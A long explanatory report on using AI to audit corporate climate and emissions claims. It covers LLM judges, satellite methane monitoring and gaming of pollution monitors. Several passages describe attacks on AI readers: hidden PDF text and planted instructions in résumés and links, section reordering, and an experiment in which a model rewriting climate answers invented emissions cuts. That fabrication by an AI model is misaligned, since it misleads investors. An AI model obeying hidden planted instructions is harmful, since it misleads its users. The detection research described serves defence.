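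The two sets of claims also differ in how their truth was determined. The 51 cases come from news reports and regulatory records, such as rulings by Britain's advertising regulator. For the larger set, a language model used news articles to write truthful and misleading claims, then labelled those claims itself. A high score on that set therefore measures agreement between two models about the content of news articles.

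Kaoukis and colleagues used a fairly small model from Google's Gemma family, and DeepGreen ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer reading errors but wouldn't improve the answer keys.

### Emissions as the test

In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) compared the climate language of 828 US-listed companies with their emissions. They used keywords to find relevant paragraphs and ClimateBERT models to classify them. They counted a company as committed if more than 40% of the climate paragraphs in its report expressed a commitment, and 86.5% of companies met this threshold.

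Companies with higher emissions were more likely to make commitments, although the researchers had expected the heaviest emitters to avoid explicit commitments or keep them vague. About 82% of companies in the lowest bands for Scope 1 made commitments, compared with over 90% in the higher ones. An auditor that rewarded commitments would therefore tend to favour big polluters. These companies have more emissions to cut and more investors asking about them, so the pattern doesn't mean they were lying. The study compared companies' emissions in a single year, so it couldn't test whether any company had made the cuts it described.

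Bose and Bouraoui predict emissions from company finances and don't use the report's text. Their model is trained to match the emissions data that companies must by law file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies report these figures themselves, and the same filings are the ones the study checks for misreporting. If every steelmaker understated its emissions by 10%, the model would learn that level as normal.

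### What a conformal bound guarantees

Any prediction of a company's emissions will be somewhat wrong, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap between the predicted and reported figures should arouse suspicion. Bose and Bouraoui use conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from a model's past mistakes. They have the model predict emissions for companies it wasn't trained on, then sort the errors by size. If 95% of the errors are smaller than 5 million tonnes, the margin is roughly 5 million tonnes either way.

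The method is attractive because it works with any model; a bad model just gets wider margins. If the next company is a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones, its reported figure has about a 95% chance of falling inside the range. The guarantee covers the reported figure because the model was trained on reported figures. The bottom of the range is a statistical estimate of what similar companies report, not the lowest emissions physically possible for a company of that size, as Bose and Bouraoui describe it.

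In the test, the range contained the reported figure for 60 of 64 companies, close to the 95% target. But the margin on either side of the prediction is 5.6 million tonnes for small companies, 55 million for medium-sized ones and 271 million for large ones, while the median company reported only 0.9 million. If the model predicted 60 million tonnes for a medium-sized company, any report between 5 million and 115 million would fall within the range. When the prediction is smaller than the margin, as it probably is for most companies, even a report of zero would fall within it.

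Perhaps for this reason, Bose and Bouraoui count any shortfall below the prediction and use the margin only to scale it. About 60% of companies had a shortfall, but this isn't the rate of greenwashing, because a large share would fall below such a prediction even if every company were honest.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new company could swap places with any earlier one without changing the probabilities. This may be reasonable while companies don't know about the audit. Once they do, a medium-sized company that emits 100 million tonnes could work out its range of 5 to 115 million and report 10 million. If every company did this, all the reported figures would fall inside their ranges, and the method would appear to work perfectly even though the auditor would learn nothing about true emissions. Recalculating the margins from the new reports wouldn't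 help, since those reports would already be false.

A company might also change the prediction, for example by leasing a plant instead of owning it, which could reduce the assets and capital spending that the model uses. When Bose and Bouraoui added random errors of up to 25% to the financial data, the share of companies inside the range stayed at 93.75%. But random errors push predictions both up and down, whereas a company trying to pass would push them only in the direction that helped it.

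### Consistency and truth

An auditor that reads only companies' reports must give the same verdict to two food manufacturers with identical reports, even if one has cut its emissions by 20% and the other has left a factory out of every table. A better language model would not change this. EmeraldMind has this limitation because all the evidence in its graph comes from what companies wrote about themselves. DeepGreen partly avoids it by using an outside rating, but the quality of its flag then depends on how the rating agency got its information.

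A consistency check can still show that something is wrong. If page 4 gives one total for 2025 and page 87 gives another, either at least one is false or they cover different sites. Software can easily find such conflicts across hundreds of pages, which is tedious work for people. But agreement between figures proves much less than a conflict does, and companies can run the same check before they publish. The remaining contradictions will tend to come from careless companies, including honest ones that corrected an old figure in one place and forgot to correct it in another.

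### What regulators have built

Regulators were slow to adopt these tools. In ESMA's survey, which covered the year to August 2023, three national authorities used advanced software to supervise fund managers, and none used it to supervise companies that issue shares or bonds. Most of the other authorities were developing such tools or considering it, so more probably use them now.

The simplest tools ESMA describes search documents for a list of words associated with environmental and social topics. These raise many false alarms, and staff have to refine the list over several rounds of testing. Even so, a word list can cut the number of documents people must read by several orders of magnitude, which matters when 25 of the 29 authorities say they lack resources. ESMA also discusses software that scores the tone of a text, and more advanced machine learning. It treats all of these as ways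 to decide what to look at, and leaves the judgement to supervisors.

The documents can also be hard to collect, because some websites block automated collection or forbid it in their terms of use. ESMA expected a central EU database to provide companies' annual reports, including the sustainability sections, from July 2027. The database won't hold all the press releases and marketing material, where companies may be less careful about what they claim.

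## How companies write for machine readers

Once investors or regulators use software to read company reports, companies have a reason to write for the software. Most of the evidence that they do comes from US financial filings, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) puts online and for which it published download records for many years. Researchers know much less about sustainability reports, although the experiment closest to an AI audit used companies' answers about their climate targets.

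### Who downloads the filings

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used the SEC's download records to estimate what share of each company's audience was machines. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. The heaviest users included hedge funds that trade by algorithm, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. A download doesn't prove that software analysed the text, so these figures are an upper limit on machine reading.

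For each new filing, the researchers averaged the number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Companies with higher averages published filings that software could parse more easily, with properly labelled tables and numbers that a program could pick out. Downloads by people showed no such link.

An auditor should welcome edits that help software read a report correctly. If the food manufacturer labels its emissions table clearly and puts a plain heading on the note about the bakery, software is less likely to misread the table or miss the note. These edits tie the auditor's verdict more closely to what the company did, so they aren't gaming.

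### Avoiding the words that software counts

Changes in tone are harder to defend. For years, researchers measured how negative a text was by counting words from a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard. It worked badly on company filings because almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", aren't negative in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for filings. It became the leading list for software that scores sentiment, so companies could look up which words counted against them.

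Cao and colleagues treated the publication of the list as a natural experiment. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have cut the words on the new list after 2011, but not the negative words in the Harvard dictionary. The data fit this prediction. Use of the listed words followed parallel trends at companies with high and low machine readership until 2011, then diverged. After 2011, a one standard deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 listed words per 100. The average filing contains 1.63 per 100, so a 50,000-word filing would have about 50 fewer listed words out of roughly 815. Use of the Harvard words didn't fall and may have risen slightly, which suggests that some writers swapped in synonyms.

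The words that companies dropped most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged". Several of these refer to events that investors need to know about. Companies were recovering from the financial crisis, so they may have had fewer bad events to report. But the result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and a better economy should have reduced their use of the Harvard words too.

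In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets each word in the context of its sentence, so swapping one word for another should help a company less. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to count negative sentences in annual reports. The SEC's download records had ended by then, so the researchers looked instead at how much of a company's stock belonged to investors that had advertised AI jobs, and at how many people with IT degrees lived in the states where its investors had their headquarters. Companies that scored higher on either measure cut their negative sentences more after 2018. This evidence is weaker than that from 2011 because the study left out 2018 and its data ended in 2019, so it covers only one year after BERT's release. Still, it suggests that companies keep adapting when auditors replace a word list with a better model.

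Executives also adapt how they speak. Cao and colleagues cite the head of the investment firm Man Group, who was coached to avoid words that trading algorithms might pick up. On recorded earnings calls, managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive to voice-analysis software, even after the researchers accounted for how good the earnings news was.

Companies that were about to raise money cut the listed words more than others did, while companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. This fits the earlier argument that liability makes text that is easy to produce more reliable. The listed words also predicted stock returns less well after 2011, which is consistent with companies learning to avoid them, although many trading signals fade after publication.

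An AI auditor can avoid most of this problem by not scoring tone. To check the manufacturer's 20% claim, it has to find out whether the company sold a site, and it can do that however positively the report describes the sale.

Manipulation is hard to measure directly. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (Ervine, 2025) describes an attempt by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who had chatbots score 80 management discussions from 20 large US companies for signs of manipulative tone. Companies with weak finances scored significantly higher. But the scoring counts upbeat language alongside poor results as a sign of manipulation, so weak companies would tend to score higher even if every company wrote in the same style.

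### Rewriting climate answers for an LLM judge

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far rewriting can improve a company's score. It used the answers that 1,416 European companies gave in 2022 to two questions from CDP's climate questionnaire, on emissions targets and progress. CDP had put 147 of these companies on its A List of climate leaders.

The LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scored answers in two ways: by rating each one from 1 to 5, and by comparing an answer with 24 others and taking the share of comparisons it won. Its instructions were to value accuracy, specificity, completeness and clarity, and to ignore length.

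The researchers then picked 100 companies outside the A List at random and had the same model rewrite their answers to look greener. One set of rewrites had no limits. For another, they told the model not to turn plans into completed actions or targets into results. For the strictest set, they also told it to keep the original word count.

One company had written, in broken English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigerant gas. With both limits, the model corrected the English and changed little else. With only the accuracy limit, it added unnamed "advanced" technologies and about a paragraph on the company's dedication to the environment. With no limits, it also falsely claimed that the company had already achieved a 10% cut.

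| Answers from companies outside the A List | Average rating (1 to 5) | Distance from A List ratings | Average share of comparisons won | Distance from A List comparison scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 | 48.2% | 0.24 |
| Rewritten with accuracy and length limits | 3.20 | 0.11 | 50.8% | 0.18 |
| Rewritten with accuracy limit only | 3.52 | 0.03 | 58.7% | 0.11 |
| Rewritten with no limits | 3.59 | 0.02 | 61.8% | 0.08 |

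(The paper's own results table labels the accuracy-only column "fixed length", but the discussion in its text shows that this is a mistake.)

The distance in the table is the earth mover's distance. It measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other group's distribution, as a fraction of the length of the 1-to-5 scale. The scale is 4 points long, so a distance of 0.17 means an average move of about 0.7 points. After the accuracy-only rewrite, the distance fell to about 0.1 points.

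Chuang and colleagues call the judge "quite robust". They point out that the average rating rose by only 0.24 points under the strictest limits, and that no answer went from a 1 to a 4 even with no limits. But the gap between the groups was only about 0.7 points, so the strictest rewrite closed about a third of it and the accuracy-only rewrite closed about four fifths. An investor who used these ratings to pick out climate leaders would have had great difficulty telling the two groups apart. The researchers acknowledge that small changes in score can make weak companies look like strong ones, which is hard to reconcile with calling the judge robust.

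They argue that some rewrites contained false claims, which no judge that sees only the text could be expected to notice. That is a fair defence of the judge, but people who rely on the score could still be misled. The only safeguard on accuracy was an instruction to the model, and the model sometimes invented percentage cuts in emissions anyway. Because no expert checked the rewritten answers, it is unclear how much of the 0.56-point rise came from false claims and how much from better presentation.

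Some of the gain may have been deserved. Many of the companies came from countries where English isn't the main language, and clarity was one of the judge's criteria. But some of the strictest rewrites replaced useful information with platitudes or obscured it with jargon.

Longer rewrites also scored higher, by about 0.125 points for each 10% of extra length. To see whether length alone was responsible, the researchers repeated each original answer twice. Most ratings fell slightly, so they concluded that length itself didn't raise the judge's scores. But they tested only repetition, which is much easier to notice than new text that adds nothing.

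A length limit is an easy defence to apply, and the gain was less than half as large when the model had to keep to the original word count. The limit may also have helped by leaving less room for invented facts. But a company with complicated targets may need the space.

Comparing answers worked better than rating them one at a time. After the accuracy-only rewrite, nearly half of the original gap remained in the comparison scores, but only about a fifth remained in the ratings. Both gaps shrank by almost the same amount, so comparison did better because its gap was wider to begin with. Comparison takes more work, since each answer needs 24 comparisons. It also scores companies only relative to each other, so the average would stay near 50% even if every company improved its text or its conduct.

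An auditor could go further by first reducing each answer to a short list of facts, such as the target, the starting year, the sites covered and the progress so far, and then scoring only that list. The company with the refrigerant target would then gain nothing from better English or unnamed technologies. The auditor would still accept the invented 10% cut unless someone asked for the company's refrigerant purchase records. Chuang and colleagues didn't test this approach.

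The experiment has other limits. The model rewrote only the weaker companies' answers, so the gap might partly reopen if A List companies used it too. It may not reopen much, because the judge rarely scored a rewritten answer much above 4. The same model wrote and judged the text, and it may have scored its own style more highly. That model, GPT-4o-mini, is far behind those of late 2026. A newer judge might give rewritten answers lower scores, but companies would also have newer models to write them.

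Companies may also be able to influence a model by reordering a report's sections, without changing any sentences. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay unwelcome information. Its main example is a University of Chicago class in which students reorder the sections of a filing to get a more favourable response, because some models tend to neglect the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias. An auditor can read a report one section at a time, or read it in several orders and investigate any change in the verdict.

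### Publishing less

Companies might also respond to AI readers by staying silent. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* offers a theory of why this would happen and tests it on US companies' voluntary forecasts of their own results.

In the theory, a company knows its own value and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing. If investors always notice silence, they assume the worst, so even a mediocre company publishes to avoid being mistaken for a terrible one. An AI reader weakens the pressure to publish if it invents a plausible figure when a company is silent. Investors can't tell invented figures from real ones, so silent companies sometimes get credit for numbers they never published. Investors also trust the real figures less, so publishing is less worthwhile.

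Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, people never miss a published figure, and the AI always invents one when there is none. Every company publishes if all readers are human, but only the better half do if all readers are AI. If each company has an even chance of a human or an AI reader, the model's formula implies that companies with values below 1 − √2 (about −0.41), the worst 29%, don't publish.

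Early chatbots did invent figures in this way. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. The model made up a forecast 61.5% of the time when a company hadn't issued one, and failed to provide the forecast 23.3% of the time when a company had. GPT-3.5 was answering without the companies' documents, so an auditor that retrieves evidence and can abstain should invent far less.

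The main test compared 1,252 companies before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, so they looked at whether any stock analyst covering a company had a technical background. After the release, companies with such an analyst became less likely to publish any forecast, relative to the others. The drop was about 20% of the average rate. For forecasts of earnings per share, it was 37%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and the gap began to open one quarter after it.

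The proxy for AI use is weak, however. In a survey the study cites, 46% of workers with STEM degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in subjects such as business and economics. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the large drop in forecasts. Companies that attract technical analysts may also have had other reasons to stop forecasting in 2023.

It is unclear whether the same thing is happening to sustainability reports. According to *Sustainability reports getting fluffier* (Cohn, 2026), they now contain less specific quantitative information and more puffery, but that could have many causes besides AI readers.

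An auditor can avoid rewarding companies for omitting data by working from a fixed list of required figures, marking each missing one as missing, and never letting a model guess. Filling a gap with an industry average causes the same problem as a guess, because any company that is worse than average gains by leaving its figure out.

### Text that people can't see

A PDF stores its text separately from the appearance of the page, so software can extract words that a human reader never sees. Some people use this to hide instructions about what an AI reader should conclude, and others hide ordinary content that they hope the software will count in their favour.

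The best data on how often this happens come from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%, for hidden text. More than 90% of these hid content, such as lists of skills, but no instructions. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, probably to satisfy keyword searches. In the dataset with the longest history, the rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The study didn't measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job.

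Zhang and colleagues call their 1% figure a lower bound because their detector may have missed some cases. But they estimate that about one in seven of its flags is a false alarm, and removing those lowers the figure to about 0.9%.

That detector looks for text that would be hard to see on the page, then uses a language model to judge whether the flagged passage looks like deliberate manipulation. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. A second detector uses a vision model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text. It takes 25 seconds and costs about a cent per résumé, but 93% of its flags are correct, compared with 86% for the cheaper method. The researchers manually checked 100 résumés flagged by both detectors, and all contained deliberately hidden text.

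The vision method sometimes timed out on documents of more than 20 pages, which would be a problem for sustainability reports. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time. Decorative text and leftover watermarks can also look like hidden content, so false alarms would need attention in corporate reports, which are full of design elements.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) uses a similar comparison. The tool first looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI. It then runs text recognition on an image of that part of the page and checks whether any of the extracted words are missing from the result. It falsely flagged about 0.09% of 3,402 documents, which included academic papers, CVs and theses. It also found real hidden instructions, some of which asked for a favourable review of a paper.

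Murray's tool first looks for instructions, so it would probably miss a hidden list of skills. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested three general detectors of hidden instructions on résumés. Two detected no more than 7% of the cases. The third detected 87%, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. A company might similarly hide favourable phrases or figures without addressing the AI, so an AI auditor should compare all the visible text with all the extracted text.

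Established businesses have tried to influence AI systems too. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in links, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies used these instructions to tell users' AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Microsoft's researchers found 50 examples in 60 days of email traffic, and one came from a security company. The effect varied between assistants and over time. An AI auditor that keeps notes from one job to the next could be vulnerable to similar instructions, so starting each audit with an empty memory is safer.

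None of these three sources reports a hidden instruction in a sustainability report, but they mostly examined other kinds of material. A large company that hid one would be taking a bigger risk than a job applicant, because its report stays public under its name and anyone can check the file for hidden text. The company would also struggle to explain such text as an accident. Checking every report is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

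### When AI writes the report

Many companies that use AI to write are not trying to deceive anyone. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* attributes up to 4.5% of new content in companies' disclosures in 2024 to generative AI. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they used AI in their work.

*More Than Human* looked for AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. This language was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest, but it didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead tended to use less of it. Calls with more AI-generated language were followed by smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, and the benefits were greater when the chief executive normally spoke unclearly.

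Those findings may not carry over to sustainability reports. The next quarter's results may contradict a manager who exaggerates on an earnings call, while a false emissions total can stand for years. But the findings show that an auditor shouldn't mark a report down just because AI helped write it. AI-detection software can't distinguish a company that used AI to clarify its emissions table from one that used it to disguise a bad year.

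Comparing the new report with last year's is more useful. The auditor can list the figures, site boundaries and events in last year's report, then ask about any that are missing from the new one. Editing that makes the food manufacturer's report read much better does no harm if the note about the bakery is still there, but the auditor should ask why if it has gone.

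## Measuring emissions from outside the company, and how those watched adapt

A company can rewrite its report, but rewriting doesn't change how much methane its wells leak. Satellites, aircraft and roadside instruments can measure some emissions without the company's help, and an AI auditor can compare the results with what the company reported. But people can learn when a sensor passes overhead and what it responds to, and several groups have changed their behaviour to suit. (Satellites also track forest clearing and ships, which auditors use mainly to trace goods.)

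### Detecting methane directly

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite measures sunlight reflected off the ground, and the dimmer that light is at those wavelengths, the more methane it passed through. Software then looks for plumes among the false signals that bright soil, rooftops and cloud edges produce.

Analysts need the wind speed to calculate an emission rate from a plume. Suppose a plume 2 kilometres long contains 500 kilograms of extra methane and the wind blows at 10 kilometres an hour. The wind carries gas along the whole plume in 12 minutes, so the source must be releasing about 500 kilograms every 12 minutes, or 2,500 an hour. If the wind was really blowing at 12 kilometres an hour, the correct figure is 3,000. Analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, so a 20% error in the modelled speed causes a 20% error in the emission rate.

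A sensor's detection limit is the smallest emission, fire or clearing it can reliably pick up. The limits in the table are rough because they vary with wind, sunlight and the brightness of the ground. *Avoiding methane emission rate underestimates when using the divergence method* (Roberts, IJzermans and colleagues, 2023) describes how satellites trade detail for coverage. TROPOMI, a European instrument, covers the globe every day in pixels of 5.5 by 7 kilometres. GHGSat's commercial satellites produce pixels of 50 by 50 metres, but only for chosen targets.

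| Method | How often it can look | Rough detection limit for methane |
|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Daily, if the sky is clear | Several tonnes an hour |
| GHGSat | When someone orders an image | 100 to 200 kilograms an hour |
| Aircraft with an imaging sensor | During a survey, perhaps a few times a year | About 10 kilograms an hour or more |

All three could therefore miss a site with a hundred leaks of 5 kilograms an hour each, spread over a large area, although together the leaks release half a tonne an hour.

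Missing pixels can also make emissions look too low. Roberts and colleagues, some of whom worked at Shell, studied a method that calculates emissions from how the flow of methane changes between neighbouring pixels. Each calculation needs eight valid neighbours. If 30% of pixels are missing at random, only about 6% of locations will have all eight. Averaging the flows over many days before the calculation fills most of the gaps, and in simulations this removed nearly all of the error.

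With that correction, the researchers estimated that the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field, released 3.1 million tonnes of methane in 2019, 2.4 million in 2020 and 2.7 million in 2021, each with an uncertainty of about a fifth to a quarter. The apparent 23% fall from 2019 to 2020 is therefore hard to distinguish from no change, and an auditor would have the same trouble checking an oil company's claim of a 20% cut.

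### Finding flares by their heat

Oil wells often produce gas that the company can't sell profitably, so it burns the gas in a flare. An open flare is much hotter than a crop fire or a warm roof, so a heat sensor can pick it out at night. Analysts estimate the flame's temperature and size from its brightness at several infrared wavelengths, then convert these into a volume of gas burned. The standard sensor is VIIRS, according to *Methane emissions from gas flaring being hidden from satellite monitors* (2024) from the Payne Institute, whose own research group produces the flare data. VIIRS instruments fly on satellites that pass over most places once by day and once by night.

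The World Bank uses satellite data to track flaring, which rose for a third straight year in 2025, according to The Examination's *Companies are burning off more gas from oil fields* (2026).

However, heat sensors miss the worst flares, those whose flame has gone out. The gas escapes unburned and the heat signal disappears, so a dangerous fault looks like a reduction in flaring. The non-profit Carbon Mapper found that flare stacks accounted for 5% of the methane plumes it detected in the Permian in 2019 but 12% of the methane.

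Even a lit flare leaves some gas unburned. The University of Michigan's *F3UEL Fugitive Emissions from Flaring* explains that the usual assumption about flare efficiency comes from a limited controlled study in the 1980s. The assumption matters because a flare that destroys 95% of its methane releases two and a half times as much as one that destroys 98%. Michigan's researchers sampled working flares from an aircraft, covering three US basins in 12 flights of four to five hours each.

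### Estimating emissions from activity

Carbon dioxide is harder to measure from above than methane because the air already contains so much of it. Climate TRACE, a coalition of non-profits and universities, instead estimates how hard each plant is working. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, give the basic calculation:

activity = capacity × share of capacity used

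emissions = activity × emission factor

For example, a 1,000-megawatt coal power station running at full capacity would generate 8.76 million megawatt-hours in a year. At 57% of capacity, it would generate about 5 million and, at 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emit about 5 million tonnes. The 57% comes from satellite images, where a machine-learning model might infer it from signs of activity such as steam rising from cooling towers.

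The project publishes monthly figures with a two-month delay. Its estimates for individual facilities cover 74% of the world's emissions from human activity. For power stations, Lancellotti and colleagues could check their results against measurements at the plants. The average error across 7,163 of them was 1.25 million tonnes a year, on estimates that ranged from zero to 35 million. If the owner of the station in the example claimed a 20% cut, the auditor would be looking for a change of 1 million tonnes, which is smaller than the average error. Some errors may repeat each year and cancel out when the auditor compares years, but the auditor can't tell from the average how many do.

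Most other industries lack enough direct measurements for such a test. Researchers instead check one part of the calculation or compare the result with other datasets, which may share its mistakes. Peer-reviewed methods cover more than 99% of the power-sector emissions that Climate TRACE estimates, but only 37% of those from manufacturing.

An auditor also needs to know how each estimate was made. Where Climate TRACE lacks observations of a plant, it may divide a regional or national total among the facilities there. That is reasonable for a map of world emissions. But if the food manufacturer's bakery were assigned a share of a national total, its figure could fall because other bakeries closed, and might not change if the company installed cleaner ovens. Some inputs also come from companies' own reports, so an estimate that matches a company's report doesn't always independently confirm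 it.

Large disagreements are more useful. Lancellotti and colleagues mention several companies for which Climate TRACE's estimate was more than three times what the company disclosed. A gap that large justifies investigating whether the company underreported, the two figures cover different sites, or the estimate is wrong. For a company like the food manufacturer, which reports 80,000 tonnes from many small sites, the gas supplier's delivery records would be much more precise than any satellite measurement.

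### From a plume to a company's claim

Suppose a gas producer claims that it leaks less than 0.2% of what it produces, but a satellite detects 1,000 kilograms of methane an hour near one of its wells. The auditor can't conclude from this detection alone that the claim is false.

It can be hard to tell which company is responsible for a plume. The climate news outlet Drilled, in an investigation of certified "low-methane" gas, notes that gas sometimes travels less than 50 metres from a well to a processing facility. A single GHGSat pixel could include equipment from both, and they may belong to different companies. Even when the auditor can identify the equipment, one firm may operate it while three others own shares, and accounting rules let companies choose whether to count emissions by ownership or by control. The auditor therefore needs an up-to-date map of equipment and the company's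 stated accounting boundary before it can assign the plume.

Then the auditor has to work out how long the leak lasted. A leak of 1,000 kilograms an hour releases 3 tonnes in three hours and 8,760 tonnes in a year. If a satellite detected the plume on three of ten passes, the simplest estimate is that the source leaks 30% of the time and releases about 2,600 tonnes a year. But with only ten passes, the data would fit anything from roughly 600 to 5,700 tonnes. The calculation also assumes that the site behaves the same whether or not a satellite is overhead.

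The leak counts as Scope 1 emissions for the gas producer but as Scope 3 for the food manufacturer that burns the gas, so it is irrelevant to the manufacturer's claim to have cut Scope 1. To compare methane with carbon dioxide, the auditor also has to pick a period. A tonne of methane warms the climate about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or about 80 tonnes over 20 years.

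A claim of zero is the easiest to test. Drilled reports that aerial surveys in 2024 detected three very large methane releases at ExxonMobil's Poker Lake complex in New Mexico, while the company's state filings for 2024 and 2025 reported no venting or flaring there. Exxon did not reply to requests for comment. The complex has held an A rating since 2022 from MiQ, a certifier that covers about a fifth of US gas production. MiQ's chief executive objected, correctly, that camera footage alone can't show that a plume went unreported, since it could appear in an emissions inventory under another heading, such as equipment leaks. The mismatch still gives an auditor a specific date and location to ask the company about.

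MiQ's own auditors might not have asked that question. They visit once a year with advance notice, though they don't always say which sites they will see. They review the operator's estimate of its emissions and take no independent measurements.

### Methane alerts and EU rules in 2026

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the largest public system for acting on plumes, the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). MARS uses AI to screen images from more than 30 satellite instruments and notifies governments and companies. AI lets its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). The models flagged 80 to 85% of confirmed plumes before an expert looked, and people found the rest. An analyst checks every AI detection before UNEP sends an alert, which makes a false accusation less likely, but UNEP still can't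 send alerts for plumes that both the software and the analyst miss.

Few alerts get a response. *Plug the leaks* (Down To Earth, 2025) reports that the response rate rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, and *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (Global Issues, 2026) puts it at only 13% by July 2026. UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80% of major leaks by 2030, which only ten countries do now. According to the magazine New Energy World, a response means that someone investigated the cause and shared information about it, which some countries lack the technical means to do. An auditor shouldn't treat an unanswered alert as proof of indifference, or an answered one as proof of a repair.

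UNEP credits the system with helping to stop 41 large sources in 11 countries. According to Baker, in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*, these sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. UNEP compared the climate benefit to a year's emissions from almost 24 million cars. That comparison appears to count the methane already released as the saving. It also holds only if methane's warming effect is measured over 20 years, since measuring it over 100 years would give about 8 million cars. Companies' impact claims should be checked for the same problems.

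The UN said in October 2026 that companies do not properly measure the methane from more than half of the world's oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026).

The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, was supposed to change this for fuel sold in Europe. It requires energy companies to measure and report methane, repair leaks and limit flaring, and it extends some of these duties to imports. On 19 November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the import rules. Importers' monitoring, reporting and verification duties would start in January 2029 instead of January 2027, and reporting of methane per unit of energy would move from August 2028 to August 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the deal a week later by 341 votes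 to 224 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*, 2026). Member states' governments still had to endorse it.

The European Commission had already advised member states in July not to impose penalties from 2027 to 2029, according to Argus Media's *EU recommends three-year pause on methane penalties* (2026). This may matter more than the delay, because detection does little to deter companies if member states don't impose the regulation's fines, which can reach 20% of annual revenue.

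Importers also won't have to trace gas physically to the well. The law firm Linklaters reports that the Commission's guidance allows for gas mixed in transport or storage. Satellites can test a producer's claims about its wells, but because gas from dozens of Permian producers mixes at one hub before reaching the coast, an importer's claim about a particular cargo will depend on contracts and certificates.

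### Cleaner air on monitored days

The best evidence that people adapt to a sensor's schedule comes from US air pollution monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions on factories and highway projects. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites sample only one day in six, and published the sampling schedule in advance.

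In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to check the air around 1,193 of these sites on the other five days, from 2001 to 2013. At about 10:30 each morning, the satellite measured how much sunlight airborne particles blocked in 10-by-10-kilometre squares. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days probably came from the monitoring schedule.

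Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap near sites that sampled every day. More than 800 other monitors mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit, and they showed no gap either. When the EPA retired a site, the gap around it closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. People had apparently been suppressing pollution on those days without increasing it on the others.

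A 1.6% difference would barely matter to an auditor by itself, but the gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual limit, and it vanished when pollution was far below. A fixed limit gives sites near it more reason to game. An average over all sites would hide most of the gaming, so an auditor looking for it should concentrate on sites near the limit.

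Individual factories seem unlikely to have organised this, since they rarely know last month's readings and the penalties fall on the whole county. Zou points to local governments, which do see the readings. Many issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. In data on 6,232 warnings, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That is about 100 extra warnings, which can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can more easily cut back for a day.

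More frequent sampling largely solves the problem. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a response at such sites far from any daily monitor. By EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on the six-day schedule and $41,000 on a daily one. Switching all of the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily sampling would have added about $12 million a year to the whole network's cost of $48 million.

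Sampling on random days would in principle be cheaper than sampling daily, but the EPA judged it too hard to administer. Someone also has to know the date to load the filter. If that person works for a local government that fears a penalty, they may leak the date or tamper with the monitor. Even a daily monitor can miss emissions, because it measures air at one point and a factory may be several kilometres downwind.

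### Fires that moved past the satellites

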